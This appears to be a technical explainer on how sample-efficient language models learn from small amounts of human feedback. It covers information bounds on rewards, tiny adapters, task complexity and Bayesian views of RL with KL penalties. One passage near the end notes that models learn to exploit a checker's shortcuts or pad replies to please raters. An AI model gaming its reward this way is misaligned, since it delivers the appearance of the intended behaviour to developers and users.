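# Sample-efficient learners and the influence of human feedback on their behaviour

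## What sample efficiency is, and what shapes a model's behaviour

Sample efficiency describes how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The term applies to people and animals as well as machines, but much of the current interest in it comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is first trained for a very long time on text, most of it written by people who were not writing for a model, and then trained more briefly to behave as its makers want. The shorter training includes human feedback, meaning the ratings, comparisons, corrections and example answers that people supply. Feedback has always been a small part of what goes into a model. Models now pick up new behaviour from very few examples, and it is not obvious whether this gives the people who supply the feedback more or less influence over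 the result.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The text itself supplies the training signal, so nobody has to grade the predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

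People still shape the outcome of pretraining, because they choose the text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. With the most computing power they tested, the newer text made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient. They warn that better data may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text.

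Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the developer switches to a smaller, more carefully selected dataset, such as mathematics, code and text that other models wrote for training. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives a question, it may answer or write more questions in the same style.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts to turn the base model into an assistant. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. In the early days, people wrote many of the responses by hand. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, that people now put much of that effort into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

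The next stage is preference optimisation. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, though even that one may not be good. Training then makes the model favour responses like those that raters preferred. Some methods train the model on the comparisons directly. Others first train a reward model, which learns to score responses as the raters would and is then used in their place. The comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer cannot simply buy an old collection and reuse it. Collecting comparisons is expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000. Professional workforces supply most of the comparisons for the best-known models, and ordinary users supply some by clicking on the reply they like. Other AI models also supply comparisons, but nobody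 outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing the final answer with the correct one. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. The model writes its own training text and the program provides the training signal, though people still write many of the problems and marking schemes. Companies do not always separate this stage from the previous one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) divides training into only two stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and says that reinforcement learning teaches models like Anthropic's to write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless.

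Once the model is in use, instructions and examples in a prompt change what it does without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the signal comes from whoever wrote the prompt. Some systems also keep learning after release, through stored memories or further changes to their weights.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expresses the common view that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training (everything from SFT to RLVR) lets the model access it. This doesn't fully explain behaviour, because a base model trained on both courteous and rude replies knows how to write either, and that knowledge doesn't determine which it will write.

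### Learning from scratch and learning after pretraining

Any claim about sample efficiency depends on what the learner knew at the start. A language model that starts from random weights learns slowly. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compares the amount of language that models and people learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered roughly 200 million words or tokens by adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that fits only the upper part of the range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and a millionfold difference would take 200 trillion.

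Comparing the sample efficiency of people and models may be unfair, because people have a head start from evolution that could count as pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, only 1–2% of which codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so people cannot inherit anything like a trained network. That seems right about storage, but a small amount of well-chosen starting structure could still greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs. Patel also guesses that evolution found good settings and learning objectives, so part of the human advantage may be inherited.

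People also learn from sight and sound. Counting these raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and cuts the gap to very roughly a thousandfold. Patel objects that people who are blind or deaf miss a large part of this input and are no less intelligent.

A third hope is that bigger models will close the gap, since they learn more from each token. Patel tests this with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, which gives the loss (the prediction error) of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

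L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, and the fitted exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Model size and data appear in separate terms, so making the model infinitely large removes only the middle term. If the developer splits computing power optimally between size and data, the middle term is β/α times the last. An infinitely large model could then reach the same loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data, or about 8.5 times less, which Patel rounds to ten. Even if the gap is only a thousandfold, a tenfold saving would still leave a hundredfold gap.

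The calculation extrapolates very far from a fitted curve, and it describes models trained on most of their text only once. Other ways of training might do better. Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of web text, so Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, study how to pretrain when the text is fixed but computing power is not.

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of its base models that could easily be mistaken for a sudden gain in sample efficiency. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (in Raschka's example, "chocolate" after "I really like"), averaged over the text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for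 OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability on the correct token grew by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

The fall in loss is real progress in prediction, but it is not evidence that models need less data, because the chart plots loss against release date. To show a gain in sample efficiency, it would have to plot loss against the amount of training text, since a model can reach a lower loss by training on more or better text, or with more computing power. Raschka wanted to see the same plot against training compute. On the forum LessWrong, gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the loss fell because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem just as two years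 of research came into use together. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the code sample is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models cut text into tokens.

The earlier, flat part of the curve is more useful here because it shows that a great deal about a model can change while its skill at predicting text stays the same. Loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and Don't Worry About the Vase credits OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning models. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all.

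A model's behaviour can also change quickly. If you give a pretrained model three customer complaints, each followed by a label such as "billing" or "delivery", it will usually label a fourth correctly without further training. Its training data already included many complaints, labels and lists of examples, so the three examples only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

Patel's essay contains a serious objection to taking this too far. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, yet developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and the model can learn nothing from these attempts unless some succeed.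 A few examples are still enough to bring out something the model can nearly do already, but a difficult skill that it lacks takes a great many. Much of what human feedback is used to teach, such as a polite tone, a shorter answer or a refusal to help with a crime, seems to be something the model can nearly do already.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Even early work used little human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used about 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to move in ways that the reward model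 scored highly. The person then compared new clips, and the cycle repeated.

The robot needed many hours of simulated practice, but across the experiments in the paper people judged less than 1% of what the learning systems did. The method was efficient in its use of human labels but not of practice, so it helps to ask what a learner uses efficiently whenever the term comes up. The 900 comparisons still decided the outcome, because nothing else in the set-up favoured a backflip over a hop or a fall. If the person had preferred hops, the robot would have learned to hop.

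Unlike that robot, which had no habits when the feedback arrived, a language model has a prior, meaning the tendencies it has before a given signal reaches it. These tendencies come mainly from its pretraining data and architecture, and feedback has to compete with them.

### Three measures of influence

"How much feedback did the model get?" can mean several things. One is the feedback's share of the data, the fraction of all training examples or tokens that it makes up. Another is the amount of information in the feedback, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A third is counterfactual influence, which is how differently the model would behave if somebody changed or removed the feedback.

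Suppose a base model has trained on 10 trillion tokens and answers half of all French questions in English. Raters then make 1,000 comparisons of 500 tokens each, always preferring the French reply. The comparisons total 500,000 tokens, or one for every 20 million the base model trained on. Each choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information, so all the choices together carry at most 1,000 bits. After training on them, the model answers French questions in French nearly every time. The feedback is tiny when measured in tokens or bits, but it has changed about half of the model's replies to French questions. If the raters had always preferred English, it would instead have changed the half that were already in French.

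Feedback can also take up more of the data yet have less effect on behaviour. A million further comparisons that favour grammatical sentences over garbled ones would take up a thousand times as much of the data, but they would change almost nothing because the model already writes grammatically.

Counterfactual influence is the relevant measure of who or what determines a model's behaviour, but it is awkward to work with. Removing the feedback and reversing it give different results; in the French example, reversal makes about twice as much difference as removal. The influences of separate signals also do not add up to 100%. If the demonstrations in SFT had already taught the model to answer in French, removing either the demonstrations or the comparisons alone would make no difference, but removing both would. Measuring any of this directly requires training a second model without the signal,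 which is cheap for a small model but very expensive for a frontier one.

If the learner becomes more sample-efficient, so that it learns as much from 50 comparisons as it once did from 1,000, each rater's choice counts for about twenty times as much as before. But the model also learns faster from the rest of its training data. A few dozen web pages on which an assistant answers French customers in English may now be enough to push it the other way, and so may a handful of careless ratings.

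The raters' comparisons also leave some cases undecided. A French speaker might ask, in French, for a cover letter to a firm in London. "Reply in the language of the question" and "reply in the language that suits the user's purpose" both fit every comparison the raters made, but here the first rule calls for French and the second for English. Which one the model follows depends on its prior, meaning which rule was more likely before any rater was involved. With 1,000 comparisons, a few might have covered such a letter. A developer who stops at 50 because 50 are enough leaves more of these cases to the prior.

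## Counting the information in feedback

The raters' 1,000 choices in the French example carried at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about as much as a short text message. The arithmetic is right, but the amount of information in a training signal is different from the size of the change needed to alter a model's behaviour. People can easily confuse the two when they cite sums like this, as they often do, to argue that post-training can only adjust what pretraining has already built. Researchers have now estimated both quantities.

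### What one label can carry

The information in an event depends on how surprising the event is. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight chance that comes off carries 3. A label that comes out "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise carries, on average,

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

This average, the label's entropy, peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. At 99%, a "no" carries 6.6 bits but occurs on average only once in a hundred labels, and a "yes" carries almost no information.

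N binary labels can come out in at most 2^N patterns, so they can steer a learner to at most 2^N different results. This limit is not very restrictive, since twenty labels are enough to pick one result out of about a million.

Other kinds of human feedback can carry more information. A rating on a seven-point scale carries up to 2.8 bits, and a ranking of four replies, which has 24 possible orders, carries up to 4.6. A 500-token example answer carries hundreds of bits because each token is somewhat unpredictable. Raters often provide less than the maximum. If they pick the reply they would prefer on reflection only 75% of the time, and make random errors otherwise, each choice carries at most 0.19 bits about their real preference, so it takes more than five such choices to match one reliable choice.

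### Tokens and attempts

Pretraining supplies information much faster than feedback does, because the text contains the right answer at every token. Suppose the right answer is a single token that the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. Seeing that token in training gives the model 16.6 bits. If the model has to guess and a checker marks the guess, each guess yields about 0.0002 bits on average, because a wrong guess was already nearly certain. At a probability of 50%, both methods yield 1 bit.

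In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information real models get per token. Ord's figure is no more than about 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it, since a partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model may write a long chain of reasoning before it receives a single mark. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord therefore estimates less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, at most one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining rate. Agents may write a million tokens before anyone can tell whether they succeeded, which lowers the figure to less than 1 bit per million.

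Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens of text. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network cannot fill all its storage with knowledge. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have kept about 0.2 bits per token. Schulman also estimates that a typical token carries closer to 1 bit of information than 3. Even so, 0.2 bits per token is 2,000 times Ord's maximum for long reasoning runs.

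Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model learns from its training signal. Much of the information in pretraining data is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment online. Partial credit could raise the rate for reinforcement learning, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each score.

### A prediction about small adapters

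Schulman gives a more careful version of the one-bit argument for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. After each attempt, these methods compute the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. They multiply this direction by a number called the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same problem. The direction depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Anything the update reveals about which answers earn a reward has to come through the advantage:

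I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

G is the update, R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, and the left-hand side is the information one gives about the other, given the training so far. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size.

In one of Schulman's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Its 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes.

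The true figures must be lower. If the first model already solved 90% of its problems, the 320,000 bits would shrink to about 150,000. When the attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The same reasoning applies to human feedback that passes through a reward model. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and then uses it to score 5 million attempts. The scores may amount to millions of bits, but the comparisons provide at most 50,000 bits about what the raters wanted, and no later computation can add to that. The rest reflects the reward model's prior and incidental details of its training. A large reinforcement learning run can therefore contain very little human judgement, even though every score is used in place of a human rating.

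Schulman predicted that so little information would fit into a very small part of a network. The test used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA

B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model. Schulman's team trained this model by reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems, using either an adapter or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and tried many learning rates for each. The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token carries information, small adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, as if they had run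 out of capacity.

The result fits the prediction but is a weak test of it, because at 2 bits per parameter a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly twenty times what the run could have supplied. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by taking four models that had already been through reinforcement learning and training adapters on their base models to imitate them. Adapters with under 0.5% of the base model's parameters matched the accuracy of the originals on two maths tests.

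### The shortest program that does the job

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. The hypothesis comes from the 2023 paper on LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Critics pointed out that a model fine-tuned on a few examples can often still improve a lot with more examples, and supporters could answer that they had meant something else by "knowledge".

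Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the disputed words with something measurable, the length of a computer program. Take a task T, such as solving grade-school word problems, together with a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

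C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the same except that the program may use the weights θ of a trained model without counting them toward its length. A program that solves 90% of word problems would presumably have to be very long without a model, since it would need to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic, but a few lines might be enough with a good one. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple once a pretrained model is available. The definition sets no threshold for "simple", so the hypothesis is expressed as a curve of performance against program length, and readers can choose which lengths count as superficial.

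No method can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some programs put worked examples in the prompt, some contained a small training set and fine-tuned the model on it before answering, and others contained a finished adapter. The researchers used the model itself to compress the examples, since text that a model can predict takes few bits to store. They counted the script and its data toward the length, but not standard software libraries.

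On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised one, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the script that runs the model. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, a 3,992-bit program raised the score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Instruction following took more bits, and scores peaked at a little over 1.25 megabytes.

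Getting the best performance out of a pretrained model could take far more information than these figures. Olmo3-7B needed 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on instruction following. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off on GSM8K only at 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, neither model improved much with programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. Post-training had shortened the required program by a factor of hundreds to millions, depending on the model and task.

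Some of that drop may come from practice for the tests, because both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and the instruction-following test. SmolLM3's post-training also used 37.5 billion tokens, so making the final step so short took a great deal of work. The top scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which post-training adds no ability.

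A short program can bring out a harmful ability as well as a useful one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring the danger of releasing a model's weights by how much the weights shorten the program needed for an unsafe task.

### An update of 26 bytes

Even a rank-1 adapter is enormous next to the smallest updates that work. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix only along its own strongest directions:

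W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe those directions and come from W itself. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all layers can share. Reinforcement learning brought Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each.

How impressive this result is depends on the model's starting score, which the paper gives as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the main results table, where 76% is a smaller model's score. Training the 13 parameters therefore added either fifteen points or about three. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

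Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with small updates. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The base model also mattered. Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. To get close to their best scores, larger Qwen models also needed smaller updates, in absolute terms, than small ones. The size of the update seems to depend as much on how far the model is from the behaviour as on how complicated the behaviour is.

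An update of 26 bytes (208 bits) can take much more than 26 bytes of feedback to find. The GSM8K run used 90,000 marked attempts, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes through the set. Much of that marking may have been unnecessary. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) replaced GRPO with a search that tries values for the trainable parameters, marks the model on a batch of problems and uses all the results so far to choose the next values. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 marked answers on average, while GRPO used 101,000. (Both figures are for a model that always picks its most probable next token, and only the search can train for that directly.) Better ways of using feedback can therefore make a model look more sample-efficient without any change to the base model.

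Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put small updates to a different use. An update of C bits is one of at most 2^C possibilities, which leaves little room to do well on the training problems by luck. If every answer scores 0 or 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model's true accuracy falls below its measured training accuracy by no more than

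(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For their maths model, with 456,285 problems, 64 attempts at each, an update of 7,726 bits and a 5% risk, the formula gives about 9 percentage points. For an update of a million bits it would give 98 points, and the guarantee would be worthless.

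To get updates this small, Zhu and colleagues first trained an ordinary adapter by reinforcement learning. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it token by token and rounded each number to one of five values. The finished updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, all under a kilobyte, and kept 84–97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. This worked for programming, general knowledge and database queries as well as mathematics. But when they skipped the imitation step and trained TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average, so finding a good update can take a much richer signal than its small size suggests.

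### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning provides a tiny fraction of the information that pretraining does, but has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, probably because nearly all of its information concerns what the developer wants. Pretraining tests the model on every token, so most of what it teaches is about phrasing, names and whatever else is in the text, and little of it concerns any one task. A reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Over many attempts, the habits that lead to success correlate with the reward, while the effects of irrelevant habits cancel out.

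Morris and colleagues explain the weak results of supervised fine-tuning in the same way. A worked solution doesn't show which parts of it matter, so the model has to store its wording along with the method. This is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The model in their experiments was trained on solutions it had not written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training it on its own outputs might give different results.

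A few well-targeted bits of feedback are enough only if the base model is already close to the behaviour, because it learns nothing from attempts that all fail, so nobody could teach a model English this way. Midtraining helps by showing the model examples of the behaviour, which it learns from at the faster rate of next-token prediction, until it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest that for word problems, the model may already know the mathematics and need to learn little more than a habit of writing longer answers.

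Ord guesses that the shortage of information will keep models from improving at much beyond what they practise. The evidence from Zhu and colleagues is mixed. They tested each of their four specialist models on the other three subjects, and in nine of the twelve tests even the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's score. Training on mathematics helped in all three other subjects. The worst result came from a model trained on database queries, whose guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was four points below the base model's score.

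The bits in feedback are about what earns reward, which may differ from the behaviour the developers intended. If a checker accepts a shortcut, or raters favour long replies whatever their quality, the model learns to take the shortcut or pad its replies as efficiently as it would learn the intended behaviour.

### From mathematics to values

Almost all of these measurements come from tasks with an answer key, mostly in mathematics. Measuring task complexity requires a scoring rule, and there is no agreed rule for honesty or for respecting a user's wishes. The instruction-following test in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study comes nearest, but it checks things like whether a reply avoids commas. There is some evidence from human preferences. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in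 reinforcement learning from human feedback. This suggests that an update that makes a model more pleasing to raters can also be small.

Rare failures also matter more for values than for word problems. Telling the truth 78% of the time is not good enough, even though solving 78% of GSM8K is a success. Task complexity can only rise as the required performance rises, and in the GSM8K experiments programs far longer than 151 kilobytes barely improved on Olmo3-32B's 78.4%. Good behaviour in typical cases may take a few hundred bytes, while good behaviour in unusual cases may take far more, or depend on information that the feedback never contained.

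A bit count also does not measure counterfactual influence. In the French example, the same number of choices could have taught the model to answer in English.

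## How a prior and a feedback signal combine

Forty labels can greatly change the behaviour of a learner that starts with hardly any tendency, but barely affect one that starts with a firm tendency. Bayesian statistics, which describes how to revise probabilities given new evidence, has a simple formula for this trade-off.

### Counting labels against a prior

Suppose a learner has to settle how often to answer French questions in French. Its prior has an average, m, and a strength, k, which is the number of labels the prior is worth. The learner then receives n labels, of which a fraction f favour French. Its new rate is

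rate = k/(n + k) × m + n/(n + k) × f

If a prior is worth k labels and the learner receives n labels of feedback, the labels have a weight of n/(n + k) and the prior has the rest. With k = 10 and n = 40, the labels have 80% of the weight. If the prior were worth 1,000 labels, the same 40 labels would have about 4%.

The weight also measures how much different feedback would have changed the learner's behaviour. If every rater switched from favouring French to favouring English, f would fall from 100% to 0%, and the rate would fall by n/(n + k).

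| Prior | Rate before any labels | After 40 labels for French | After 40 labels for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (k = 10) | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Strong and nearly right (k = 1,000) | 95% | 95.2% | 91.3% |

Both learners count as sample-efficient if the target is 90% French. The learner with the weak prior reached the target because of the labels. The learner with the strong prior started at 95% and would have stayed above 90% even if every rater had asked for English. Reversing the labels reveals this difference, which counting the examples needed to reach the target would miss. A strong prior is an advantage only when it is right. If the learner with the strong prior had started at 5% French, it would have needed 8,500 unanimous labels to reach 90%.

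A language model has no single k, because some of its behaviours, such as tone of voice, may be very easy to shift, while others, such as grammar, may be very hard. Pretraining can even make a model easier to steer. The training text contains millions of conversations in which each speaker sticks to one language, but the language varies between conversations. A model that has learned this pattern may need only a label or two to settle on French, as if k were less than 1.

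### Reward with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the labels act through a reward for each response. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average of ln(new probability/base probability) over the new model's own responses. The developer chooses β, which sets the price of moving. For any given prompt, the best possible model under this objective has

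new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model answers a rude customer politely 1% of the time, and its other replies all earn the same, lower reward. The odds of a polite reply are 1 to 99. To make them even, exp(reward gap/β) has to equal 99, so the polite reply's reward must be higher by β × ln 99, or about 4.6β. If the base model were polite 10% of the time, the gap would only have to be β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. If it were polite one time in a million, the gap would have to be about 13.8β.

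*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the new model is the posterior, or the probabilities after the evidence. Training searches for the closest approximation to it that the network can represent. Some researchers describe the effect of examples in a prompt in similar terms.

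On this reading, the purpose of the penalty is to keep much of the base model's variety. Without it, the best model gives only the highest-scoring response, or the few tied for first, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A developer can also approximate the same posterior without any training, by drawing responses from the base model and discarding those that score poorly.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives a special case in which the Bayesian reading is exact. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response gets positive feedback, the best model is the base model conditioned on positive feedback. Suppose a base model solves a problem by three correct methods 6%, 3% and 1% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If correct answers always get positive feedback and wrong answers never do,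 the feedback removes the wrong answers and the three methods keep their proportions from the prior, so the new model uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

In the counting model, feedback gets more weight as the number of labels grows. The reward formula instead weights feedback according to β and the scale of the rewards, so a reward model built from 500 comparisons can have as much influence as one built from 500,000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a weak penalty as treating the reward almost as absolute truth, while a strong penalty makes the update modest. A developer can therefore give a small amount of human feedback a lot of influence, but doing so also increases the influence of any mistakes in it.

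### Responses the base model almost never gives

If the base probability is zero, the formula leaves it at zero whatever the reward. Language models normally give every possible response at least a tiny probability, so in principle they can learn any of them. But rewards usually have a ceiling. If they run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the largest possible gap between two rewards is 10β, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million response could reach only about 2%.

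Training also has to find the response before it can reward it. In 32 attempts at a prompt, a one-in-a-million response has about a 0.003% chance of turning up. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this difficulty with a quantity called the coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of (best model's probability/base model's probability) over all responses

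C is roughly the number of responses someone would have to draw from the base model before a good one appeared by chance. For a response that has to go from one in a million to 50%, it is 500,000. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, any algorithm that learns by sampling needs at least on the order of

min { C, exp(maximum reward/β) }

samples. The number of rewards it needs can be far smaller, if it chooses carefully which responses to have scored. A poor prior therefore makes learning expensive in computation even when it doesn't make it expensive in human feedback. The backflipping robot had the same combination of few human judgements and many hours of practice.

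In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) looked for this limit in real models. They gave models the same questions before and after RLVR, often with thousands of attempts at each, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the model solved every question both before and after training. Across all the tests of that family's second version, the trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model hadn't, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

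A question that a model never solves in 8,192 attempts may still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, so some of the 48 were probably within the starting model's reach. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and longer training with better exploration might discover more. Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning at broadening what a model could solve when Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same collection of maths problems by both methods. With 256 attempts per question, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. An example answer can show a model something it would hardly ever have written itself, so human demonstrations can teach it answers that its prior makes too rare to learn from ratings of its own attempts.

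### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible model, which training may never reach. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor strategy even in a very simple problem. If the base model rarely picks the right step, and a wrong step sometimes leads to the right answer, training can reinforce the wrong step. The same training succeeds if the base model picks the right step often enough. The prior therefore affects which solution training finds as well as how long it takes.

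Many developers also leave out the penalty or make it very small. The prior still influences the model, because training starts from the base model and usually stops long before that influence is gone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments in which an explicit penalty did little more than stopping early would have done. At a given distance from the base model, the penalty increased the reward that training was maximising, but not the reward the researchers cared about. Stopping early doesn't produce the exact posterior in the formula, so the Bayesian result is only a rough guide to runs that rely on it.

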